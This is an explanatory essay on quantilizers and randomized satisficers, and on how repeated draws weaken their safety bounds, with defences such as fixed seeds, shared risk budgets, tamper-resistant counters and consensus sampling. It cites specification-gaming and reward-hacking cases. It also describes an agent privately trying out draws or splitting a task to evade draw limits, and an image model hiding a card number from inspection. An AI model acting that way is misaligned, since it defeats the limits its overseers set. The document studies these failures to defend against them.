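# Limiting repeated draws from AI systems that choose at random among acceptable options

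## Why a single random choice can be safe

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option meeting a standard instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956, joining "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe how people decide when the best option is too hard to find. AI safety researchers took up the idea because an AI system that searches for the highest-scoring action may choose a harmful one. The score rarely captures everything the system's designers care about, so an action can score well and still do harm. A system that settles for a good-enough action is less likely to choose a harmful one.

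A satisficer usually has many options that are good enough, which form its acceptable set. A randomized satisficer picks one of them at random. Each random selection is a draw, and the safety argument applies to a single draw. If someone can draw again for the same task and keep whichever result they prefer, the result no longer depends on chance alone and the protection weakens. Designers can respond by fixing the randomness in advance, limiting redraws, capping the total risk across a deployment, or logging unused draws. Few studies test these defenses directly on randomized satisficers. Most of the evidence comes from proofs, cryptographic protocols, experiments on language models, records of AI services, and other fields with one-draw rules.

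### How maximizing finds the errors in a score

A reinforcement learning agent in the boat-racing game Coastrunners learned to travel in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists this as a case of specification-gaming, where an agent does well on the explicit reward but badly by its designer's real wishes. In other cases it lists, simulated walkers maximized their speed by growing large legs and falling over, and simulated swimmers gained free energy from errors in the physics of collisions. Someone picking racing strategies at random would seldom choose the circling one. The agent found it because it was searching for the highest score, and the highest-scoring strategy happened to be one where the reward didn't match the designer's wishes.

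Treat each option's score as its true value plus an error. Most errors are small, but sorting by score fills the top of the list with options whose scores are far too high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When they are rare but not vanishingly rare, optimizing the measure can set the goal back.

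A close parallel in language models is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model (a learned scorer) rates highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this is the best possible rule for choosing among the n answers if the scorer is perfect, but it can fail if the scorer is poor. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true reward either moves in one direction as optimization gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Beyond that "hacking threshold", further optimization makes the answers worse.

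Randomizing the selection changes this. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares best-of-n with a randomized rule designed to protect private data, assuming that the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution. As n grows, best-of-n's exploitation of those errors increases without limit, while the randomized rule's levels off at a finite value. However, the share of the randomized rule's answers that score higher than an ordinary sample also levels off below 100%. This is a proof about an idealized model, and the rule is not a satisficer, but the comparison isolates the effect of randomness.

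*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) compares choosing at random among good actions to randomizing Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. If Quicksort chooses its splitting points at random, no particular input reliably triggers the slow case. Similarly, a random choice of action does not reliably land on the one whose score is badly wrong. How often it lands on that action depends on the distribution it draws from.

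### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the idea into a precise design, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as what a careful person would do. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. At q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth. At q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution allows. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

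The safety bound takes only a few lines to prove. D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

1. The quantilizer keeps a share q of the total probability and scales it up to 1, so an action inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q.
2. An action below the cut has Q(a) = 0. If an action straddles the cut, only the part above it counts, so its probability is at most D(a)/q.
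3. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
4. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides of step 3 by c(a) and add up over all actions: Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

No action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so expected cost is at most 1/q times as high. This guarantee depends entirely on keeping the density ratio, Q(a)/D(a), low. The design is attractive because the proof holds whatever the cost is, so people can limit a harm without having to foresee it.

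Suppose a careful person would take some harmful action one time in a million, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer takes that action with probability at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000, and never takes it if it ranks below the top 1%. A maximizer whose faulty score ranks the same action first takes it every time. One in 10,000 is still 100 times the careful person's rate, which may be too high if the harm is grave enough.

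Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better on these terms. If a strategy gives some action a probability above D(a)/q, it breaks the cost bound in the case where all of the cost comes from that action. So a strategy that respects the bound for every possible cost can give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most estimated utility possible within those limits, because it gives the best actions as much probability as allowed and the rest none.

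This rules out some designs that seem to make the same compromise. Several published algorithms add a reward term to a term for resembling human demonstrations, and a system could pick the single action with the highest weighted sum. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero. The density ratio and the possible loss then have no upper limit.

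A looser result covers other methods of keeping a policy near a trusted baseline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes that scoring error has an upper limit that depends on the policy's distance from the baseline. Under this assumption, limiting the distance also limits how much error the policy can exploit. The actual error may be lower, since a policy can move far from the baseline and still avoid the regions where the score is wrong.

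### Where the guarantee runs out

The first condition is a trustworthy base distribution. If careful people took the harmful action one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it every time without breaking the bound. A base distribution can also look safe merely because most of its actions achieve very little. If one action in 5,000 gets the task done, and half of those do harm, the base distribution does harm once in 10,000 draws. A quantilizer strict enough to pick only effective actions would do harm half the time.

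The second condition is that hidden benefits do not offset the harm. Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, have an average implicit reward no worse than −k. If implicit reward is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the expected loss from implicit reward is at most 10.

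If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is another 45 for c = 5. This happens because the demonstrator's unstated benefits can mask unstated harms in the average, and ranking by explicit reward may then keep the harms and drop the benefits. MIRI reports the same weakness in Taylor's analysis, where quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

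Carey's other cases are even less favorable. Suppose hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, but no action is worse than it looks by more than c. The quantilizer may then exclude every action with a large hidden benefit. Those actions can keep the base average acceptable even if every remaining action loses the full c. A cautious draw is then no safer than taking the top-scoring action, which also loses at most c. Carey proves that the best guarantee in this case comes from one of the two extremes, either maximizing the explicit reward or imitating the demonstrations. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only imitation keeps any guarantee, though quantilizers outperformed maximizers in Carey's own experiments even where no theorem guaranteed it.

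Deciding which case fits a real task takes judgment. A narrow task plausibly meets Taylor's conditions if modest improvement on a human is enough and the demonstrations show whatever the score leaves out. An open-ended task whose consequences spread for decades probably doesn't meet them, because both hidden harms and hidden benefits could be enormous.

Even in the good case, choosing q involves a tradeoff. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 with k = 1 raises the possible hidden loss from 10 to 100, so the smaller q improves the guarantee only if it adds at least 90 units of explicit reward. If q is too high, the system mostly takes mediocre actions.

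A reply in the comments on a newsletter post by the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A quantilizer can be approximated by generating many candidate actions with a model that imitates careful people, scoring them, and choosing one at random from the best fraction q. Only this final choice counts as a draw, not the generation of candidates.

### Acceptable sets that rest on a score alone

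Many descriptions of satisficing leave out the base distribution. In them, the system draws uniformly from all options that score above some threshold, so the probability of a harmful action doesn't depend on how likely a careful person would be to take it. This system is still a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over all available options, so the 1/q bound holds, but nobody has reason to trust the distribution it is relative to.

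The safety of a single random choice depends on what is in the acceptable set. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves this for an agent that chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. If the set holds N states and at most m of them are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is false, the agent's average true reward is at least δ(1 − m/N). This lower bound is 99% of δ with ten corrupt states among 1,000, but only about 17% of δ with ten among twelve. Raising the threshold δ can make matters worse, because uncorrupted states drop out while corrupt ones with inflated observed rewards stay in.

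A uniform draw is also sensitive to how options are counted. If a harmful plan comes in a thousand trivial variants and a safe plan in only one, the harmful plan is a thousand times as likely to be drawn. Plans that begin by acquiring resources or control open up more ways to continue, so there may be more of them above any given threshold. Under a quantilizer, the variants share whatever probability the base distribution gives to the whole family, and the 1/q bound applies to the family's total.

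Another, older objection to satisficers is that building a maximizer and handing it the task is an effective way to clear almost any threshold, so the acceptable set may include that plan. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if its base distribution gives such delegation a low probability. A satisficer that relies only on a score has no equivalent protection.

### Redrawing and the four defenses

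Everything so far assumes that the first draw is final. Suppose instead that a selector, whoever decides which of several draws to use, can ask for a redraw and set the earlier result aside as a discarded draw. The density ratio must then be measured for the whole process, including the selector, and 1/q no longer limits it. In the example above, the harmful action had a chance of up to one in 10,000. At that rate, a selector who wanted it and could draw 10,000 times would get it more often than not. Even a selector who doesn't want harm can bring back the maximizer that the random choice was meant to replace, because keeping the highest-scoring of many draws is best-of-n sampling.

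The most direct defense is to make every repeated draw return the first result. A system can do this by tying each task to one seed, the number that fixes all the random choices of a computation. Deterministic output, where the same input always produces the same output, has the same effect. Both can serve as a single-draw commitment, an arrangement that binds a system to its first draw for a task. The first draw must still be random, so the protection is lost if someone picks the seed after seeing what it produces, or if the deterministic system always returns its top-scoring action.

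A more forgiving option is to limit redraws with a sampling budget, which in its simplest form caps the number of draws for one task or one account. People often have good reasons to want a second attempt, and a limit allows a few with a known increase in risk.

Per-user limits do not cap the total risk, because a thousand users who each stay within their limit still produce thousands of chances for something to go wrong. A shared risk budget caps the risk that draws may add across a whole deployment. Each draw uses part of the budget, and once the budget is used up, the system stops or falls back on something safer, such as simply imitating the base distribution.

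A log of discarded draws lets an auditor tell whether a selection was the first draw or the best of forty. It does not prevent repeated draws by itself, and its value depends on whether it is complete and whether anyone acts on it.

Users, attackers and the agent itself might each defeat these defenses. A dissatisfied user typically just tries again, perhaps with a reworded request that the system treats as a new task. An attacker wants the harmful result itself and may spread the attempts over many accounts. The agent is the hardest to limit, because it may be able to try out possible draws internally before making the official one, or to divide one task into many. Operators can also select among repeated draws, and they usually hold the logs.

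## What proofs say about redraws and shared risk budgets

The risk added by further draws depends on how they are used. If a selector keeps one draw and discards the rest, or if the system acts on all of them, risk grows at most in proportion to the number of draws. If an agent draws each step of a long plan separately, risk can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Nearly all the evidence on these points comes from proofs, so it applies only where their assumptions hold.

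### Keeping one of several draws

Suppose a selector sees n draws from a quantilizer and keeps one. The selector can end up with action a only if a came up at least once. The chance of that is at most n times its chance on a single draw, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities. A single draw produces a with probability at most D(a)/q, so for the whole process, selector included:

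P(a) ≤ n · D(a)/q

The density ratio is therefore at most n/q, so expected cost is at most n/q times its value under the base distribution. This holds whatever the selector's goal, even if the selector looks at each draw before asking for the next, as long as there are at most n draws.

In the earlier example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes a harmful action at most one time in 10,000. A selector who wants that action and has 100 draws gets it with a probability of at most about 1%. At 10,000 draws, the simple bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk. The exact formula for independent draws, 1 − (1 − p)^n with p = 1/10,000, gives about 63% at 10,000 draws and reaches 50% at roughly 6,900. The formula assumes that p stays the same from draw to draw, which may not hold in measured success curves for real models.

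How redraws affect risk depends on how the selector chooses. Someone who always keeps the last draw without reading it still has a one in 10,000 chance of getting the harmful action. Someone who recognizes the harmful action and rejects it gets it only if every draw is harmful, which for two independent draws is a one in 100 million chance. Redraws can therefore make a system safer for a selector who is able and willing to reject harmful actions. The factor n is needed because the system can't assume it has such a selector.

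Many selectors keep the draw with the highest score. If they rank by the same estimated utility as the quantilizer, the best of n draws behaves roughly like one draw from a quantilizer with fraction q/n. For example, the best of ten draws from the top 10% resembles one draw from the top 1%. The highest density ratio is the same in both cases, but the best of ten draws lands in the top 1% only about 65% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always does.

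*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching results for best-of-n sampling straight from a reference model. One result limits the KL divergence, the average log density ratio over the selected outputs, to log(n) − (n − 1)/n. Another limits a family of measures that can put increasing weight on the largest ratios. The limit at the extreme of that family is log(n), so no output becomes more than n times as likely. For n = 100, the KL limit corresponds to a factor of about 37 and the extreme limit to 100. An operator who monitors only the KL divergence would underestimate how much more likely a rare output may have become, and rare outputs are the ones that matter for catastrophic harm.

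### Acting on every draw

Now suppose a system handles n tasks, drawing once for each and carrying out every result. Each draw's density ratio stays at or below 1/q, but the expected harm adds up across tasks, so the total is at most n/q times the base expected harm of a single task. If each task has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day may take one such action a day on average.

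It isn't always clear whether a draw counts as discarded. A user who has read a text or a piece of code can still use it after asking for another. A cautious operator would treat every draw that anyone has seen as acted on. The factor is n/q either way, so the operator can count draws without deciding which ones were discarded.

Expected harms can be added up even when the harms are correlated. If a hundred systems share a flaw and all fail on the same day, the long-run average number of failures is the same as if they had failed separately, though a hundred failures at once may be much harder to recover from. The sum assumes that the expected harm from each action doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Selling a block of shares is harmless, but if thousands of copies of a trading system sell the same shares within a minute, the market may crash. The expected harm from each sale on its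 own is close to zero, so adding up thousands of them doesn't reflect the risk of a crash.

When a harm requires several actions together, the ratios multiply. Suppose the harm occurs only if the same unusual action is taken in three tasks, and careful people independently take that action 1% of the time in each. Under the base distribution, the combination has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take the action 10% of the time in each task, which raises the probability to one in 1,000. The harm becomes a thousand times as likely even though every draw stays within its tenfold limit. MIRI mentions Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and combinations like this are one way that can happen.

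### Drawing a plan one step at a time

The same multiplication occurs within a single task if the agent draws each step of a plan separately. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys problems in many sciences where the density ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios of its steps. A quantilizer that draws each of T steps from the top fraction q can therefore make a plan (1/q)^T times as likely as it would be under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, that is a factor of a million after six steps. Even with q = 0.9, which drops only the worst tenth of the options at each step, the factor passes 37,000 after 100 steps.

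Practically every plan the agent produces has a ratio of (1/q)^T, because every step comes from the top fraction. Harm rises by as much only if the harmful plans also rank highly at each step. Records of human behavior give little help in finding out whether they do, because with q = 0.1 and six steps, the agent could have produced only one in a million human plans. According to Chen and colleagues, if the steps' ratios are independent and identically distributed, the second moment of the sequence's ratio, which governs how noisy estimates from such records are, grows exponentially with the number of steps.

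An agent can avoid the compounding by drawing once from a distribution over whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The ratio is then at most 1/q for the entire policy, however many steps it takes. An agent that draws separately at each of 100 steps would need a q of at least about 0.955 at each step to stay within the same overall factor of 100. It would then drop less than 5% of the options each time, which is close to plain imitation.

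*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a further bound for its agent, which draws only once. The agent explores until it has seen every state, then goes to the state it draws and stays there. If at most 0.1% of all states have a false reward and the threshold is well chosen, the agent's long-run average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that enough states have high rewards. The bound doesn't cover harm done during exploration, because a finite initial period doesn't affect a long-run average.

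Repeatedly picking a new state would leave the expected average reward unchanged but raise the chance of ever visiting a bad state. If ten of 1,000 candidate states are corrupt, a single draw has a 1% chance of picking a corrupt state, while 100 draws have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The 63% figure is the relevant one when a single visit causes permanent harm.

For tasks with many steps, Carey also treats whole policies as the options. In the experiments, the quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations that scored highest over a complete episode. The trained networks still chose moves one at a time, and Carey notes that they only approximated the quantilizer in the theorems, so the guarantee might not apply to them.

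To draw a whole policy at once, the designer needs a trusted distribution over complete policies and a utility estimate for each, and the policy has to cover surprises in advance. An agent that redraws whenever something unexpected happens is back to drawing in steps. The designer can avoid this problem if a plan's harm is just a sum of penalties for the states it passes through. Chen and colleagues explain that when only long-run averages matter, statisticians can use the ratio of how often two processes visit each state, which doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. The designer can then limit this ratio and ignore the product. This doesn't work for a harm that depends on the order or combination of steps.

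### A budget for a whole deployment

Because expected costs add up across tasks, an operator can cap the total. For each task, let n be the number of draws, q the quantilizer's fraction and c the base cost, which is the expected cost of one draw from the base distribution. The operator chooses a tolerated total B and requires that

Σ (n/q) · c ≤ B

where the sum runs over every task in the deployment. This rule is arithmetic built on Taylor's bound rather than a tested system.

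For example, suppose only catastrophes count, and each has a cost of 1. The base cost is then the chance that a careful person causes a catastrophe in one task, say one in a billion. Suppose B is one in 1,000. The expected number of catastrophes is at least the chance of one or more, so B also caps the chance that the deployment ever causes one. The sum of n/q over all tasks can be at most B divided by the base cost, which is one million.

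| Fraction q | Draws per task | Risk added per task, at most | Tasks within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A service with a million users could not give each of them a single draw at q = 0.01, because the first 10,000 users would exhaust the budget. At ten draws per task, the budget covers only 1,000 tasks. An operator can mix settings, for example by splitting the budget equally between 5,000 single draws at q = 0.01 and 500,000 acts of imitation. Tasks with lower stakes use less of the budget. If a routine job has a base cost of one in a trillion, the same budget covers ten million single draws at q = 0.01.

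Ten draws at q = 0.01 use as much of the risk budget as one draw at q = 0.001, but the single draw scores better. On average, it ranks around the top 0.05% of the base distribution, compared with about 0.09% for the best of the ten. An operator who only wants higher scores would therefore do better to lower q and forbid redraws. Redraws are worth the budget they use when the person choosing knows something the utility estimate leaves out, such as which of several drafts sounds right.

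The first row of the table matters most for very large deployments. At q = 1 the system only imitates careful people, who still occasionally cause catastrophes. A million actions use up the budget, and a billion bring the expected number of catastrophes to one. Falling back on imitation when the budget runs low therefore only slows the rate at which it is used up. For a billion acts of imitation to stay within B, careful people would have to cause no more than one catastrophe per trillion actions on average.

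One could object that people doing the same work would have caused the same harm. An operator who accepts this could count only the excess over the human rate, (n/q − 1) · c, against the budget, and imitation would then use none of it. That seems fair if the system replaces work that people would have done anyway, but it is harder to defend if the billion actions happen only because the system made them cheap.

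All of this depends on c, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure a chance of one in a billion. Even three billion recorded actions without a catastrophe would barely establish it at 95% confidence. If the true rate is ten times higher, the total risk is too, but the operator's tally won't show it. A plan drawn in T steps can also use up the risk budget at once, because the operator must replace 1/q with (1/q)^T. At q = 0.01, a single three-step plan with a base risk of one in a billion uses the full amount.

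### Redraws that depend on what came before

Researchers in differential privacy have worked out the theory of budgets like this in detail. Differential privacy adds random noise to answers about a dataset so that they reveal little about any one person. Changing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε measures the privacy loss. Since each answer reveals a little, a data owner sets a total budget for privacy loss and stops answering when it runs out.

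Composition theorems bound the total loss from many answers. In basic composition the losses add up, so 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each have a total loss of at most 100. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) restates the advanced theorem, whose bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers when each loss is small. For the same 10,000 answers, that bound is about 6.3, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

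The advanced theorem's saving does not carry over to a risk budget. Privacy loss is the logarithm of a ratio, so adding losses amounts to multiplying ratios. This corresponds to drawing a plan in steps, where each step adds ln(1/q) to the logarithm of the plan's density ratio. The theorem saves so much because privacy losses vary from answer to answer and partly cancel out, but practically every action a quantilizer draws has the same ratio of 1/q, so its steps don't cancel out. For separate tasks, the operator adds up expected costs, not logarithms, and again there is no saving.

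Rogers and colleagues point out that the earlier composition theorems required the analyst to fix the number of questions and the privacy loss from each in advance. In their example, an analyst keeps asking until an answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody can state the total loss beforehand, because the process might run indefinitely. A user who redraws until satisfied is doing much the same thing.

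Their solution is a privacy filter, a rule that checks the losses so far after every answer and stops the process before the total exceeds the budget. They also define a privacy odometer, which reports a running upper limit on the loss without a preset budget. They prove that adding up the losses gives a valid filter and a valid odometer, even if the analyst chooses each loss after seeing earlier answers, but that plugging those losses into the advanced formula does not. A valid filter can still keep nearly all of the advanced formula's savings, though an odometer must sometimes give up a little more of them.

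Simple addition works for a risk budget too. Whatever has happened so far, the next draw adds at most c/q in expected cost, and the filter blocks any draw that would take the sum of these amounts above B. The sum therefore stays within B in every possible history, so the expected total cost is also at most B. The user can stop, continue, change tasks or choose a different q at any point without breaking the bound.

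The argument holds only if c is right for the next draw given everything that came before. Because harms can combine, the base cost of selling shares may be tiny on an ordinary morning and large after thousands of other sales. A filter that looks up a fixed c for each type of task would not account for this change, so the operator has to revise c as conditions change or treat the linked tasks as one. It is also unclear whether unused budget should carry over, because an agent might save it up for one large gamble.

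### Who holds the counter

A filter cannot enforce its limit if someone can set its counter back. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing privacy systems. Only one kept its budget in storage that survives a restart, and that one had no protection against an attacker who controls the storage. Such an attacker can restart the system from an older saved state in which the budget is still full, or start several copies from the same state so that each uses the full budget. These attacks work even if the program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, because the environment loses its memory when it restarts.

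Jin and colleagues keep the count in a separate module that accepts updates only in sequence. Their system records the new budget and the answer before it releases the answer. If it released the answer first, a crash before the recording would leave the analyst with an uncounted answer. The system saves the answer because the noise is random. If it recomputed a lost answer, it would probably give a different one, and an attacker could compare the two. Jin and colleagues prove that someone who controls the storage and the network learns no more than a trusted data owner would have revealed. The proof assumes that the hardware and the module can be trusted. In their tests, the protection slowed queries by a factor of 1.1 to 3.2.

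The same failures would matter for a limit on draws. If an operator runs a system in 50 data centers and gives each its own counter with the full allowance, the deployment can use 50 times the intended budget. A crash between showing a draw and recording it allows an uncounted redraw. Scheduled resets are more of a policy question. A risk budget of one in 1,000 that refills every month allows a risk of up to 1.2% over a year and 12% over ten years, so it would be wrong to describe it as a total limit.

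In most deployments the operator would hold the counter, and the operator also profits from additional draws. Jin and colleagues' design makes the record hard for a storage provider to falsify, but the data owner, whom they assume to be honest, still chooses B. With AI services, this would mean trusting the operator, which has the strongest reason to raise the limit.

### Users who exhaust a shared budget

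If everyone draws on one budget, someone can exhaust it and leave the rest with refusals. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this problem in a draft web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases. The user's browser keeps the privacy budgets. The original design relied mainly on a separate budget for each web domain that asks for data, and the authors prove that such budgets can fail even if the domains aren't working together. One domain's results can influence which ads people see, which changes the data that another domain later measures. In the worst case, the excess loss grows in proportion to the number of domains.

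A single global budget fixes this but is easy to drain. For example, if the global budget is 4 and the limit per domain is 0.5, eight fake domains can empty it, and a malicious page could use all eight in one visit. Limiting the number of requests works poorly because many requests reveal nothing and use no budget, so a strict limit mostly hurts honest sites. Limiting how fast the budget may fall stops sudden attacks, but patient attackers can stay below the limit.

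Tholoniat and colleagues instead tie use of the budget to people's deliberate actions. They set quotas, measured in privacy loss, for sites that show ads and sites that sell products. They also limit how many new domains can start using the budget after a single user action, and suggest a limit of two or three. The damage an attacker can do then depends on how many real people the attacker attracts and how much those people do, so inventing more domains no longer helps. They prove this and tested the design on real advertising data. The draft standard has adopted the design.

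Some of this carries over to AI systems. A quota should count risk instead of draws, since ten draws at q = 0.01 use as much budget as 1,000 acts of imitation, and an attacker would choose the riskier draws. Quotas also need to be tied to something that is hard to multiply. Counting draws per account is weak because an attacker can open more accounts. Genuine user actions may work less well here than in a browser, because a single instruction to an AI agent can start thousands of tasks. Shared limits can also leak information. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that someone can infer things about other people's queries from whether their own query is allowed.

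An honest majority can use up the budget just as completely. The operator then faces pressure to raise B, and no theorem rules out such an increase.

### Redrawing by a fixed rule

Redraws are less dangerous if a fixed rule decides which draw to keep. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes such a rule for combining several models when some of them may be unsafe and nobody knows which. The rule is meant to guard against harm that inspection can't find, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. It requires some number s of the models to be safe and a way to compute each model's probability of producing a given output, but it doesn't require a single trusted base distribution.

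The algorithm runs for at most R rounds. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and looks up the probability that each model gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. If all the models give an output the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts. With three models and s = 2, if one model gives an output a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it one in a million, the ratio is about one in 300,000, so the algorithm almost certainly rejects the output.

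The safety proof resembles the one for n/q. In any one round, the chance of returning a particular output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which is no higher than the average over the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance of returning something unsafe is therefore at most R times those models' average risk. This bound holds without anyone having to define in advance which outputs are unsafe.

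A higher R makes the algorithm abstain less often. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and about 1% with 44. Under the simple bound, the risk at 44 rounds could be up to 44 times that of the safe models, but another result in the paper implies that the factor never exceeds 10 in this example, regardless of the number of rounds. This is because the acceptance rule is the same in every round, so more rounds make the algorithm more likely to return something without raising the share of unsafe outputs among those it returns. That limit doesn't apply when someone who wants a harmful output chooses among the draws, and their chance of getting one approaches certainty as the number of draws grows.

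Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from the open model Janus-Pro-7B. Each of the 30 prompts had two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time, but consensus sampling returned none. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, as the authors acknowledge, because the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it stand out sharply from the ordinary sources. Language models may overlap very little on long texts even when they are all safe, and the algorithm would then abstain nearly every time.

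The cap of R rounds applies to a single call. Kalai and colleagues state that their bounds hold for each prompt separately and that repeated calls can accumulate leaked information or unsafe responses. A user who gets an abstention or dislikes the answer can call again, and m calls raise the limit to m × R times the safe models' risk. With four rounds, one call can leak at most about 2.3 bits of a hidden message. Each card number in the image test took 67 bits, so 29 calls at that rate could leak one in full. An operator would still need to count calls across the deployment. If the safe models' average risk is one in a billion per prompt and the tolerated total is one in 1,000, as before, the budget covers 250,000 calls of four rounds each.

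## What proofs say about fixed seeds and deterministic outputs

An operator doesn't need to count repeated calls if they all return the first draw. A fixed seed has this effect, and it keeps the 1/q bound as long as the seed is random and unrelated to the task. The protection weakens once people see what the seed produces, because they can reuse a harmful output or look for a request that leads to one. It also weakens if someone can choose the seed. Most of the evidence comes from proofs about randomized algorithms, and some comes from experiments on image generators.

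### A frozen draw and a top choice

Computers usually make random choices with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a seed into a sequence of random-looking numbers. The seed and the request determine a quantilizer's output. If the operator picks the seed at random without regard to the task, action a comes up with probability Q(a), which is at most D(a)/q, just as with a fresh draw. A user who repeats the request 100 times with the same seed gets the same result every time, so the chance of ever getting a is still at most D(a)/q. With fresh draws, that chance could be up to 100 times as high.

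Other systems are deterministic because they always return the top-scoring or most probable output, without a random draw. The chosen action has a probability of 1, so its density ratio is 1/D(a). Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's that covers this case. It says that any strategy's guarantee is no better than that of a quantilizer whose q equals the lowest ratio of D(a) to the strategy's own probability of a, across all the actions it might take. If careful people take the top-scoring action one time in a million, a system that always takes it has the guarantee of a quantilizer with q at one in a million, which is almost no guarantee.

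Always returning the most probable output is less dangerous when the choice is simple than when the output is long. If careful people take the most common action half the time, always taking it has a density ratio of 2. An action that common can't be very harmful unless careful people do a lot of harm. But if a text has 100 words and each has a 90% probability given the words before it, the whole text has a probability of about one in 37,600, so always returning it has a density ratio of about 37,600.

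Averaging is a third way to get a deterministic output, and it can produce an action outside the base distribution. In one of Carey's experiments, a simulated hopping robot learned from human demonstrations in which each joint moved forward, moved back or stayed still. The trained system used the average of the predicted movements. If half of the demonstrators leaned forward and half leaned back, the average would be to stand still, which none of them did. The strictest quantilizer still clearly outperformed plain imitation on this task, but the 1/q bound can't explain why.

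A draw frozen by a fixed seed can also be the same as the most probable output. A very accurate model of one person at one moment might predict a single action with near certainty. A quantilizer using that model would have almost no other actions to choose from and would do little more than imitate the person.

### Why the best cautious policy is random

In an ordinary decision problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. This is not generally true of quantilizing policies. The proof concerns an agent that moves between states and may incur hidden penalties in some of them. The only assumption about these penalties is that their average under the base policy is limited. The best guarantee then comes from maximizing expected reward minus an amount proportional to the highest density ratio of any state, which is how often the agent visits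 the state divided by how often it would under the base policy. If the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, the best policy doesn't need to remember the past, but it may need to choose at random.

A one-step example shows why. Suppose careful people choose equally often among ten actions with visible rewards of 1 to 10, and the average hidden cost of their choices is at most 1. A single action could account for all of that cost, so its own hidden cost could be as high as 10.

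- Always taking the best action guarantees 10 − 10 = 0, and every other fixed choice guarantees less.
- Choosing at random among the top five has an average reward of 8 and an expected hidden cost of at most 2, so it guarantees 6.
- Imitating careful people guarantees 5.5 − 1 = 4.5.

Fixing the random choices in advance doesn't contradict this result. An agent can make one random choice for each possible history, then follow those choices mechanically. Before it makes them, its expected reward and its expected visits to each state are the same as if it chose along the way.

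The fixed choices have to depend on the history, not just the current state. Suppose an agent at a locked door waits with 90% probability at each step and otherwise tries another route. If it chooses again at each step, it leaves after ten steps on average. If it chooses once for that state and reuses the choice, it has a 90% chance of waiting forever.

The guarantee of 6 also assumes that the hidden cost doesn't depend on the outcome of the draw. Suppose the frozen draw selects the action with a reward of 8. An opponent who knows this and can influence where the cost falls could put the full cost of 10 on that action, leaving a net reward of −2.

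### Before and after people know the output

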